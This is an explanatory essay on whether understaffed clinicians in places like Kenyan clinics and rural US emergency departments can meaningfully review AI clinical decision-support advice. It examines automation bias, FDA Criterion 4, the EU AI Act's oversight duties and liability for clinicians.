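# Can overloaded clinicians independently review AI recommendations?

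## What independent review means, and what an understaffed facility is like

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a health worker patient-specific information or recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Older systems apply fixed rules, such as a warning that two drugs interact. Some newer ones use large language models, which can process a clinician's free-text notes and return advice in prose. The clinician usually makes the final decision. Lawmakers and policymakers commonly treat this as a safeguard, assuming that she checks the reasons for a recommendation before acting on it. It is much less clear that clinicians can do this in understaffed facilities, where they see very many patients.

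At a crowded clinic in Nairobi, a mother might bring in a two-year-old who has had a cough and fever for three days. The clinician, who is not a doctor, types the child's temperature, weight and breathing rate into the electronic record. Advice appears beside her notes, saying that the child probably has pneumonia and should be given amoxicillin by mouth, with a dose. She can accept the advice, change it or reject it. Twenty people are waiting outside. This visit is invented, but Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested a set-up close to this one in 16 Kenyan clinics, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. There, advice appeared without the clinician asking for it, nothing obliged her to follow it, and the median visit lasted 11 minutes.

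### Reading, examining, approving

Reading the recommendation takes the clinician a few seconds, but examining its basis is a different kind of work. The basis is the patient data, the medical evidence and the method the software used. In this visit, she would have to ask whether she counted the child's breaths while he was calm, because a crying child breathes faster and the diagnosis may depend on the count. She would check that the guideline behind the advice fits a child of this age. She might remember that the mother mentioned a rash after an earlier course of penicillin, which is recorded on a paper card but not in the electronic record. She would also want some idea of why the software suggested pneumonia when malaria or a simple cold could also explain a fever and a cough. Approving the recommendation takes only a click, and the record of that click doesn't show whether she examined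 the basis first.

Independent review means that a clinician examines the basis for a recommendation well enough to accept or reject it on her own judgment. She has to know enough to have a reason for rejecting it, but she does not have to rebuild the software's model or reread the trials behind the guideline. Agreeing with the recommendation does not prove that she has reviewed it. If she already suspected pneumonia, she may look less closely at a recommendation that matches her suspicion, a habit that AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, lists under confirmation bias.

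The expectation that someone will examine an AI's recommendations comes from several sources. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets several conditions. One of these, now known as Criterion 4, is that the software is meant to let a health professional independently review the basis of its recommendations. The European Union's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to be designed for human oversight. *Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues, 2026) notes that guidance from the World Health Organization (WHO) sets out principles on human autonomy, safety, transparency and accountability.

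Tambone and colleagues add that meaningful oversight takes competence and independent judgment, not just a human's formal presence in the decision loop. AHRQ similarly warns that clinicians are moving from making decisions to reviewing a machine's output as "the final filter", a job people don't always do effectively or consistently.

### Who does the reviewing

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people. The average across the 38 mostly wealthy countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is 3.9, according to the OECD's *Indicator overview*. *Measuring the composition and availability of human resources for health by sex* (GBD 2023 Human Resources for Health Collaborators, 2026) gives a finer breakdown, with estimates of the health workforce in 204 countries and territories. The table shows some of its figures for 2023, converted to workers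 per 1,000 people.

| | Doctors | Nurses | Nurses per doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.29 | 1.45 | 5.0 |
| Western sub-Saharan Africa | 0.15 | 1.10 | 7.3 |
| Kenya | 0.30 | 2.06 | 6.9 |
| South Asia | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.0 |
| High-income countries | 3.65 | 12.18 | 3.3 |

The estimates are loose. Kenya's density of doctors could lie anywhere from 0.13 to 0.66, though even the top of that range is less than a fifth of the high-income figure. The last column bears most directly on review. Africa is short of nurses as well as doctors, but the gap in doctors is wider, so the person in front of the screen is less likely to be a doctor there than in a rich country. (South Asia, with about as many doctors as nurses, does not fit this pattern.)

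In Kenya and many other countries, that person is often a clinical officer, a clinician who is not a physician. Kenyan clinical officers train for three years and then complete an internship. Clinical officers deliver much of primary care, and Agweyu and colleagues note that these clinicians often face complex diagnosis and treatment decisions with no senior colleague to consult. Elsewhere the reviewer may be a nurse, or a single general doctor who covers everything from childbirth to road accidents.

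The shortage of clinicians is unlikely to ease soon. WHO's *Africa’s health workforce expands but shortages, unemployment and migration intensify* (2026) puts the African region's health workforce at 5.72 million in 2024, which is 46% of what it needs, and projects a shortage of 5.85 million by 2030. Training is only part of the problem, since about 943,000 trained health workers in the region had no job in 2024. African health ministers have endorsed a plan to add 3 million workers by 2035, but WHO's *African countries commit to train and retain 3 million more health workers* warns that without decisive action the shortage could exceed 6 million by then. WHO's *Health workforce* projects a global shortage of 11 million by 2030, up from the 10 million it projected in 2022. The GBD collaborators estimate a much larger gap of 7.1 million doctors and 23.9 million nurses and midwives. They measure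 need by the staffing a country would require to score 80 out of 100 on an index of effective health coverage. By any of these estimates, many clinics will get decision-support software well before they get a second clinician.

Rich countries have understaffed facilities too, mostly in rural areas. Camargo, Boggs and colleagues (2025) surveyed US emergency department directors for *Lack of 24/7 Attending Physician Coverage in US Emergency Departments, 2022*. Of the 4,621 departments that answered, 344 (7.4%) did not have a fully qualified physician on duty around the clock. In North and South Dakota, the share was above half. Most of the 344 were in critical access hospitals, which are small hospitals that the federal government supports to keep some hospital care in remote areas. Half of the 344 could not always reach a physician elsewhere in their own hospital by voice, 19% could not always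 reach one outside it, and ten departments had neither option around the clock.

Primary care is similarly scarce in rural America. The Commonwealth Fund, a health policy foundation, counted five or fewer primary care physicians in 45% of rural counties, and none in 199 of them. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants fill much of the gap. In 2024, 66% of rural patients on Medicare, the federal insurance mainly for people over 65, saw one for primary care, according to the National Rural Health Association's *Rural Healthcare Workforce* (2026). Urban areas have shortages too. KFF's *Primary Care Health Professional Shortage Areas (HPSAs)* shows that 92.3 million people lived in officially designated shortage areas, urban and rural, at the end of 2025.

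Unlike the Nairobi clinic, these American emergency departments are quiet. Among the 344 departments, 92% had fewer than 10,000 visits a year, or under 28 a day. The clinician on duty there has nobody to ask, while a clinician in a crowded clinic is short of time. A clinical officer in Nairobi may have both problems. A display that makes the basis for a recommendation quicker to read would help in a crowded clinic, but it would do much less for a physician assistant on a night shift who has read the basis carefully and still cannot tell whether it is sound.

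### How review fails

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion. Researchers first described it in aviation and later documented it in clinical decision support, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The bias leads to errors of commission, in which the clinician follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which she fails to act because nothing prompted her.

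Giving amoxicillin to the child with the earlier rash because the panel recommended it would be an error of commission. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an experiment in which many of the mistakes were also of this kind. Radiologists read mammograms far less accurately when a supposed AI product suggested the wrong category. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* uses the term more narrowly, only for cases where clinicians follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In a crowded clinic, the more common failure may happen earlier, when nobody asks about penicillin and the clinician has no contrary information to weigh.

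As an example of omission, *Deciding with the machine* (Limongi, 2026), an editorial on nursing, describes a novice who delays reporting a patient's subtle decline because "the system did not flag anything". *MDEF-AI*, a proposal for evaluating clinical AI, explains why this is tempting. A clinician who trusts a system to catch disease will take the absence of an alert as evidence that there is no disease, and the more she trusts the system, the stronger that evidence will seem to her. The inference is fair if the system misses few cases among patients like hers, but she may have no way of knowing whether it does.

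People monitor automated systems poorly, especially highly reliable ones, so a clinician whose software is nearly always right may grow less watchful and miss its few errors. AHRQ calls this decline a vigilance decrement. Suppose the software is wrong once in a hundred recommendations and a clinician sees forty patients a day, with one recommendation each. She would get little practice catching errors, because she would meet one only about every two and a half days and her checks in between would find nothing. After months of correct doses, a nurse might stop comparing the weight in the record with the weight on the scale. If a colleague then typed 21 kilograms for a child who weighs 12, the resulting dose would be nearly twice what it should be. More accurate software would make such events rarer, but it would also make it harder to stay alert for them.

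Alert fatigue is a decline in attention to alerts after many irrelevant or wrong ones. Limongi describes a ward nurse who receives her third alert of the night for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She has examined the patients and considers them stable, and after weeks of false alarms she dismisses the alert by reflex. An internist interviewed for *Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care*, a study of doctors' experience with such tools, said, "I spend more time dismissing pop-ups than focusing on care." In the same shift, a clinician can dismiss good advice because of alert fatigue and accept bad advice because of automation bias. A hospital therefore can't tell from a high acceptance or dismissal rate whether anyone looked at the basis for the recommendations.

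Nominal review is when a clinician approves a recommendation without examining its basis. Late in the afternoon, the clinical officer sees her ninth patient with a cough that day, reads the drug and the dose, and clicks "accept". This usually does no harm, because the advice is usually right. If most of the clinic's approvals are like this one, its practice has become de facto reliance, a pattern of care in which decisions follow the software because nobody has examined its recommendations, whatever the official procedure is. The clinician is still responsible, but Limongi objects to leaving all liability with the professional who "should have verified" when the system never gave her real conditions for doing so.

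### Three views

One view is that clinicians can review recommendations if the software shows the basis for them. Criterion 4 rests on something like this idea, and Limongi leans the same way, since an alert that displays its trigger, variables and degree of uncertainty gives a nurse something to judge. Others hold that clinician review cannot be the main safeguard, however good the display, because people are bad at monitoring machines that are usually right. They think safety has to come mostly from testing the software, limiting its uses and monitoring its results. A third view is that some recommendations should go without case-by-case review, so that clinicians can save their scarce attention for the cases where it is most likely to matter. Under this arrangement, called selective review, people examine only cases chosen by risk, uncertainty or sampling. A person could consistently hold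 different views about different recommendations, such as a reminder to vaccinate and a dose of insulin.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. One question is whether clinicians have time to examine the basis for a recommendation during a short visit that already has to include the history, the physical examination and the prescription. Another is whether clinicians who do examine the basis notice mistakes, since extra time helps little if they still miss them. It is also uncertain how much better tools would help. A nurse anaesthetist quoted in *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems*, a review of interview studies, doubted that many colleagues would have the time or desire to read a secondary display.

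The views also differ on what care is like without the software. WHO reports that health workers in Africa correctly diagnose about 62% of cases and give appropriate treatment in 40% of those, so roughly one patient in four gets both. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. Neither figure shows that software would do better. But when a clinical officer rejects a recommendation or has no time to consider it, her patient gets the same care as before the software was introduced.

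## The view that clinicians can review recommendations if the software shows its basis

The clinician in Nairobi can learn things that the software cannot. She can see how hard the child is working to breathe, ask the mother about the paper card, and find out whether the family could come back tomorrow if he gets worse. Tambone and colleagues argue that responsible medical decisions depend partly on who the patient is and on what the evidence means in his circumstances, and that these questions can't be settled by better technology. The clinician also has to answer for the decision, which gives her a reason to look. This view doesn't require her to be a better diagnostician than the software, only to have information it lacks and to see how that information bears on the recommendation.

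If the panel shows only a diagnosis and a dose, the hard part for the clinician is seeing where her own knowledge applies. She would have to think of allergies unprompted, with twenty people waiting. If the panel shows under the dose that the record contains no allergy history, she only has to ask the child's mother. If it shows the breathing rate that led to the diagnosis, she may remember that the child was crying when she counted, and count again.

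Much of the basis also stays the same from one patient to the next, including the guideline behind the dose and the studies in which the developer tested the software. Someone could examine these before the clinic adopts the software and again after each update. During the visit, the clinician would then check only what varies: whether the inputs are right, what is missing, and whether the patient is unlike those in the studies. This review might fit into a short visit, depending on how long the checks take.

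Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, describe how an invented cancer centre could prepare in this way. The centre buys software that suggests a sequence of treatments for advanced breast cancer. Before using it, staff test it on 100 of the centre's past cases. They learn from the developer's documents that the training data came mostly from North American and European patients, so they teach the doctors to examine recommendations for other patients more closely. The software then supports a tumour board, a meeting at which specialists agree on treatment. It displays a confidence score and marks patients who differ from those in the training data. If the recommendation differs from the board's first opinion, the board has to discuss why.

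This is a good example of independent review, but the centre has a chief oncologist, a data scientist and a lawyer on its AI committee, and several specialists present for each decision. A clinic with one clinical officer would need someone outside the clinic to do most of the preparation.

### The four criteria in US law

American law relies on a similar idea. The Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, regulates medical devices and interprets the four criteria in the 21st Century Cures Act. Decision-support software escapes the legal definition of a device only if it meets all of them:

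1. Its intended purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from measuring equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as studies and guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or give recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
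4. Its purpose is to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the developer does not intend her to rely primarily on any of them when she diagnoses or treats an individual patient.

Software that fails any of the four criteria is a device, and FDA may require evidence that it is safe and effective before it goes on sale. A developer whose software meets all four can sell it without that examination. The clinician's review then replaces some of FDA's, so it matters whether she can do it.

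Software like the Nairobi panel would come close to meeting FDA's criteria if a company sold it in the United States. A breathing rate counted once during a visit is ordinary medical information, but hourly readings from an oxygen sensor form a pattern and would fail Criterion 1. A list of possible treatments meets Criterion 3, but a single drug with a dose may not, because FDA considers a specific instruction more than a recommendation. Since January 2026, however, the agency has said it does not intend to enforce device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use. Whether FDA would enforce device rules for such a product then depends almost entirely on Criterion 4.

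### What the developer should show

FDA's guidance explains how a developer can meet Criterion 4. It is not binding, and a developer may choose another approach that also enables review. The agency recommends providing four kinds of information.

The developer should first state what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients. The developer should also list the inputs the software needs and explain in plain language how to obtain them, why they matter and how good the data must be. For the child with the cough, the developer could explain that the breathing rate is valid only if the child is calm.

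The guidance also calls for a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the software. This should describe the general method, such as expert opinion or machine learning, and the data used, so that the clinician can judge whether the data represent her patients. It should also give the results of clinical studies and identify patient groups in which the software performed unevenly or was not tested. A clinical officer might check whether those groups include children under five or patients in places where malaria is common.

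Finally, the software should show information about the individual patient, including what is unknown and any missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs, such as a blank allergy field. FDA adds that it helps to show how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example, how it matched her data to the criteria in a guideline.

The first three kinds of information can appear in the software or in its labelling, which includes the written material that comes with it. The fourth belongs in the output the clinician sees for each patient. This fits the idea of examining the stable parts of the basis beforehand and only the changing parts during the visit, though FDA does not propose this division.

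To avoid information overload, the 2026 text also advises developers to put the information most relevant to the decision first and make further detail available as appropriate. Otherwise, documentation could follow every other recommendation in the text and still be too long to help a clinician who has only a few minutes.

FDA illustrates Criterion 4 with invented products. One that lists treatment options for end-stage kidney failure meets the criterion, but another that lists follow-up options after a mammogram does not.

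| | Kidney-failure treatment (passes) | Mammography follow-up (fails) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, user and patients | Clearly stated | Clearly stated |
| Time and training | Not time-critical; user expected to have enough of both | Not time-critical; user expected to have enough of both |
| Inputs | Clearly identified, with data-quality requirements | Too little detail on what the software takes from the record or the radiologist's report |
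| Development and testing | Named guidelines, with information on the studies behind them | 100,000 cases from 10 sites, but no details on the independence of the test data, breast density or ethnicity |
| The individual patient | How the patient matches the guideline's criteria, and which expected inputs are missing | No account of which variables most influenced the recommendation |

The mammography software could easily be the more accurate of the two products. It fails because the clinician cannot see enough to judge it, so FDA would oversee it as a device. The assumption about time is the same for both products, so it can't explain why one passes and the other doesn't.

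Another pair of examples sets a stricter standard for evidence. Software that ranks cancer drugs passes partly because it identifies the full reports of the studies it relies on and briefly summarizes the strength of each. Software that ranks treatments for depression fails partly because the user can't get the full reports. Clinicians are unlikely to read a trial report during an 11-minute visit, so access mainly helps those who study the reports beforehand or go back to them after an odd recommendation.

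### How the rule treats time

FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet Criterion 4, because the clinician is "unlikely to have sufficient time" to review the basis for a recommendation. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device. FDA adds that automation bias increases in urgent situations, when the user can't adequately consider other information.

Several of the agency's examples come in pairs that differ mainly in urgency. Software that recommends a course of care for chronic low back pain can avoid device regulation in practice, but similar software for acute back pain after an injury cannot. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease is treated more leniently than software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. However, at FDA's March 2026 town hall for industry, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*,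 an official said that some predictions of harm within 24 hours might still meet Criterion 4, and that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device.

*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, points out that the FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. An article in the National Law Review warns that the term could cover many healthcare settings.

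Under FDA's September 2022 guidance, software for time-critical decisions failed both Criterion 3 and Criterion 4. The law firm King & Spalding objected in *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* (2022) that the agency had added conditions to Criterion 3 that appear nowhere in the statute. In its 2026 guidance, FDA removed urgency from Criterion 3 and now considers it only under Criterion 4. This makes little practical difference, since the sepsis alarm is still a device and Covington judges that the overall approach to time-critical software is unchanged.

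FDA has changed how it treats single answers, which may matter more for review. The 2022 text, which the consultancy Innolitics transcribes in *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*, warned that automation bias may be more likely when software gives one answer instead of a list, because users are more likely to accept a single answer without considering other information. It also treated a risk score for a specific disease as a specific output, which failed Criterion 3. The 2026 text drops the warning, and FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device rules on software that gives a single risk score, if one score is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* calls this a relaxed reading of Criterion 3.

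Such software is still legally a device, but it can reach clinics without FDA applying the device rules, so more depends on the clinician's review. She may now see only one answer, whereas the earlier rules favoured a list, which at least shows her that there are alternatives.

The January guidance appears to be the current US position, because FDA's page for it, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), still listed it as final in September 2026.

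### Intended use and the crowded clinic

Suppose two American clinics buy the same antibiotic software. Its developer says it is for nurse practitioners and family doctors treating ordinary infections, and expects them to have enough time and training to review its recommendations. In the first clinic, visits last half an hour, so that expectation is fair. In the second, a nurse practitioner sees forty patients a day and has perhaps a few seconds to review each recommendation. The infections are no more urgent there, so the software has the same legal status in both clinics.

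FDA's reason for excluding urgent decisions also applies to the second clinic, where the nurse practitioner is unlikely to have enough time because of the queue rather than the disease. But the rule depends on what the developer intends and how quickly the decision must be made, and the guidance has no step for comparing the expected time with a clinic's actual workload. A routine recommendation can therefore meet Criterion 4 even if its users never have time to examine it. The statute allows this because it requires only that the software be intended to enable review, not that review take place.

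One could close the gap by reading "time-critical" broadly enough to include a crowded clinic. The lawyers' complaint that the term is vague suggests there is some room for this, but FDA's own examples suggest a narrower reading. They involve strokes, heart attacks, low blood sugar and poisoning by a heart drug, where the patient's condition determines how quickly clinicians must act.

The expectation that users have enough training to understand the treatment guidelines has a similar weakness. It is reasonable for a kidney specialist using the kidney-failure software, but less so for a physician assistant working alone in a rural emergency department.

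The guidance does give developers some ways to account for working conditions. The 2026 text says that the summary of the software's method should suit the "intended user and use environment", and that developers may need to test whether users can actually review the basis. A careful developer could run those tests with tired clinicians, interruptions and a full waiting room. However, when someone asked at the town hall what evidence would be appropriate, the official replied that FDA had no specific recommendations. Developers still have some reason to collect usability evidence, because the agency may ask for it if it doubts that a product meets Criterion 4.

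A defender of the rule can reply that FDA regulates products, not clinical staffing. Hospitals, their funders and state authorities decide how many people work in a clinic and what they may do. If legal status depended on the buyer's workload, developers could not plan for it, because the same software would be a device in one town but not in the next, and its status might change when a nurse resigned. Classifying the software as a device would not give the nurse practitioner more time. It would add a different kind of safeguard by allowing FDA to examine the software before she used it.

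This is a convincing defence of FDA, but it also limits what anyone can conclude from the rule. When software meets Criterion 4, a careful user with enough time and training should be able to review its recommendations. A clinic manager who concludes from this that her own staff do review them is assuming something nobody has checked.

### General-purpose language models

The rule is also hard to apply to general chatbots because it depends heavily on intended use. A company that sells decision-support software has to say what the software is for. But a clinician can type a patient's symptoms into a general-purpose language model whose developer never presented it as a medical product. She then has no labelling that describes which patients the advice suits or how well the model performed in clinical studies.

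Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether two popular models, GPT-4 and Llama 3, would give the kind of advice that FDA regulates as a device. Both readily did so across a range of scenarios, although the agency had not authorised any language model for clinical decision support. Both models are now old and their successors are much more capable, but that does not change the legal point. The study did not measure how often clinicians ask for such advice or follow it.

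At the town hall, the FDA official said that software built on a language model may meet Criterion 4 if it sufficiently enables a health professional to review the basis for its recommendations. A developer could try to do this by having the model draw on named guidelines and show the relevant passages beside the patient's data. This is much harder when the model answers from its general training, because nobody can list the sources behind a particular answer. The model can write a fluent justification on request, but that justification may not show the clinician what produced the recommendation.

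Covington lists AI among the subjects missing from the 2026 guidance. The guidance mentions machine learning as one possible method but gives developers no separate advice on how a language model should show the basis for its recommendations.

### The European duty on hospitals

The European Union's AI Act places duties on hospitals as well as developers. Dennstädt and colleagues expect the Act to class many clinical tools as high-risk, including decision support, diagnostic software and triage systems.

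Under Article 14, high-risk systems should be designed so that the people who oversee them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the systems. This goes further than Criterion 4 in one respect, because overseers need more than to see the basis for a recommendation.

Article 26 applies to the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. As a deployer, a hospital must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. It must also assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Breaches of the high-risk rules can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

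This duty covers the part of the problem that the FDA rule does not. Someone could argue that a doctor with no time to look at a recommendation lacks the "necessary support", and that her hospital is therefore in breach. But the phrase is vague and sets no minimum review time or staffing level, so a hospital might try to satisfy it with a training course and a technical support line. Dennstädt and colleagues take it mainly to mean that staff need to understand AI well enough to interpret and override it. They recommend fixed override procedures and displays that explain the output, but as good practice rather than legal requirements.

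Hospitals have also gained more time to prepare. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) records that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most high-risk clinical decision support will probably fall under the later date, because it counts as a medical device in Europe. Emergency triage systems are on the Act's list of stand-alone uses, so the earlier date can apply to them.

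The delay may be useful, since only 26% of hospital representatives in a survey cited by Dennstädt and colleagues felt ready for their obligations. But the duties could change again before they apply. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a European Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make device law the main framework for medical AI. If the proposal is adopted, the hospital's duty to support its overseers may depend on how much of Article 26 lawmakers carry over into device law.

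## The view that clinician review cannot be the main safeguard

An endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and sees a nodule that she judges to be a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the flag, the patient may go through an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the tool turns out to be right, the patient's treatment will start late and the endocrinologist may be liable for the delay.

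The case comes from *Clinician in the loop* by Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), an essay in the medical journal The BMJ. This endocrinologist is better placed than most reviewers because she is a specialist and can look at the nodule herself, but she still can't tell whether the tool found something she missed or made a mistake.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues begin by noting that the FDA, the European Union and the WHO all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. The idea comes from engineering, and it appeals because it seems to let hospitals adopt AI quickly and safely. But it gives a second job to clinicians who are already at the limits of their time and attention. They must oversee software whose workings they cannot see, and decide what each output means for a particular patient's illness, culture and values. This protects patients only if clinicians can do both jobs and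 reliably catch the software's errors, which Toro-Tobon and colleagues call a fragile assumption. If it is false, errors reach patients, and responsibility for safety moves from developers to clinicians, who remain the "final guarantors" of systems they did not build.

Bedside review is still useful, because a clinician who catches only half of the software's errors protects some patients. The argument is against treating clinicians as a failsafe. Its strength depends on how many errors they catch, which can't be determined from an essay alone.

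Toro-Tobon and colleagues also note that some medical AI is unregulated. Radiology software is usually a regulated device, but emergency departments often use unregulated risk scores that hospitals developed themselves, and the generative AI used in primary care is often an unregulated general-purpose product. A clinician who consults such a product may be the first person to check whether its advice is safe for patients like hers.

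### Related arguments

Two years earlier, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter had warned in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (JAMA, 2024) against relying too heavily on human vigilance to make medical AI safe. Their position was milder, since they also suggested ways to design systems that make human vigilance more effective. Later commentaries are blunter. Christopher Myers and two co-authors wrote that assistive AI risks placing "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians", according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025). Abulibdeh and colleagues argue in *Who's really in the loop?* (The Lancet, 2026) that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce human oversight to nominal review, with "superficial reviews and cursory approvals".

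These are opinion pieces, so their agreement shows that the view is common in leading journals but adds little evidence that it is right. Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen provide a more useful list of conditions for effective oversight. As Duke Health's *Comment* summarises it, clinicians must understand the system, have enough time to examine its output, be allowed to challenge its advice and be able to intervene in practice.

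*The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* (Preston, Habli and colleagues, 2026) explains in more detail how review can fail with digital scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. The clinician often has to check the draft from memory after the patient has left, perhaps after several similar visits. An invented symptom may stand out, but an omission is hard to see because the rest of the note reads well. Because most notes seem good enough, clinicians may spend less time checking them. The hospital also bought the scribe to save time, so a slow, careful check looks like a failure to use it properly.

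A scribe's mistake can also affect later recommendations. If the scribe leaves out the mother's remark about a rash after penicillin, decision-support software that reads the note won't warn about the allergy. The clinician would then have to catch the omission in the note and again in the recommendation.

*Evaluating Fiscal Credibility Through the Lens of Durability*, an analysis of AI documentation tools, concludes that clinicians have a "finite verification budget" and that once checking exceeds it, the tool loses legitimacy and the checking becomes extra work to manage liability. AHRQ points out that hospitals often introduce AI to reduce clinicians' mental effort, but clinicians may have to review its output less carefully to get that benefit.

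Preston and colleagues cite research across industries suggesting that neither training nor accountability is a viable way to prevent over-reliance. If that holds in medicine, a hospital that responds to a missed error with more training and a reminder of professional duty will probably see the error again.

### What nurses report

The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, published *AI Comes for Nursing* by Wells and Park (2026) in November. It opens with Susan, a fictional nurse based on real nurses' experiences, who deals with at least eight kinds of AI during a 12-hour night shift. She checks AI-generated chart summaries and orders for errors and suggests corrections, while a remote "virtual nurse" repeatedly interrupts to send her to other rooms. Wells and Park conclude that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without guidance on who is responsible for the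 tools' errors.

The evidence comes from eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses in six states and a workshop with about 60 nurses, according to the Chinese news service 格隆汇 (Gelonghui), in *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026). All the nurses belonged to National Nurses United, a union that campaigns against employers' use of AI. Wells and Park also have a clear standpoint, describing "AI" as a marketing term and stating in one heading that there is no shortage of nurses. Their study is good evidence that these problems occur, but they acknowledge that they can't say how common the problems are or compare types of hospitals.

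Timpani, one of the tools the researchers examine, schedules nurses at more than 130 hospitals owned by HCA Healthcare and gives no clinical advice. Nurses told the researchers that it had assigned six shifts in a row, ignored requests for leave and once left an intensive care unit badly short of staff. HCA replied that the opinions of 16 union members can't measure the software's performance, and that the software has saved nursing managers a great deal of time. *HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool* (Twenter, 2026) had reported similar complaints from several locations a month earlier. Scheduling affects clinical review because it determines how many patients each nurse has, and so how long she can spend on any recommendation.

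The union's own 2024 survey is older and larger. Advisory Board (2024) reported that among nurses whose facilities used automated systems to predict outcomes, complications and discharge needs, 40% said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgment. Half of all respondents said their employers used algorithms to estimate how much nursing care patients needed, and 69% of that group said the results had clashed with their own assessments, according to ASRN's *Nurses Don't Trust Employers To Safely Implement AI Tools*. The union has a stake in these results, and a clash doesn't show whether the nurse or the algorithm was right. The 40% figure is more relevant, because a nurse who can't change a score may examine its basis carefully, find it wrong and still have to work with it, so she lacks both of the last two conditions on van de Sande's list.

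### Blame for accepting and for overriding

The endocrinologist could face a claim if she follows the tool when it is wrong or overrides it when it is right. The law gives her some protection, because negligence is broadly judged by what a reasonable clinician would have done in the circumstances. A doctor who disagrees with a tool isn't automatically negligent, even if the tool is more accurate than doctors on average, because the standard depends on what a human could reasonably understand and act on, and many AI systems are opaque.

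But a court would apply that standard long after the visit, and during the visit the endocrinologist may reasonably feel that overriding the tool is riskier than accepting its flag. If she overrides it and the patient turns out to have cancer, a lawyer could use the record of the warning and her decision to ignore it. If she accepts the flag and the biopsy finds nothing, the patient is probably more relieved than angry. Overriding also takes longer because she has to write down her reasons, so in a busy clinic she has two reasons to accept the flag: saving time and avoiding a lawsuit.

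Fear of blame can also give clinicians a reason to reject the software's recommendation, because accepting it is sometimes the riskier choice. If the child in Nairobi has a severe reaction to amoxicillin, people will ask why the clinician gave it without asking about allergies.

*Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence* makes the broader complaint that the standard arrangement may reduce the clinician to a "sense check" on the AI while leaving her legally accountable for the decision. She is then a "liability sink" because she absorbs the liability. Several of the paper's authors are from the University of York. One author, Ibrahim Habli, is also an author of the article on digital scribes, so the two are not fully independent.

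Some organisations want to divide responsibility differently. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, issued a brief giving physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. The AMA has an obvious interest in spreading responsibility beyond doctors, and its brief does not change the law.

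In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) writes about the problem from a teaching hospital in Ghana. She uses "accountability vacuum" for cases where nobody is clearly assigned to choose, test, monitor and correct clinical AI, or where nobody actually does so. Laws do not necessarily fill this vacuum. Her examples include IBM's Watson for Oncology, a sepsis model from the records company Epic, and eye screening for people with diabetes in Thailand. She proposes assigning duties for the whole life of a system, including duties to investigate incidents and compensate patients.

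Moving liability to developers would help mainly by giving the people who can test the software a stronger reason to do so, though it would not by itself catch any errors. This incentive depends on injured patients bringing claims, so it may be weak where few of them can afford a lawyer.

### What would do the work instead

People who hold this view generally want more testing before software goes on sale, monitoring by the facilities that use it, audits of a sample of cases, and enough staff to leave time for review. National Nurses United argues that developers and the organisations using AI should have to show that it is safe.

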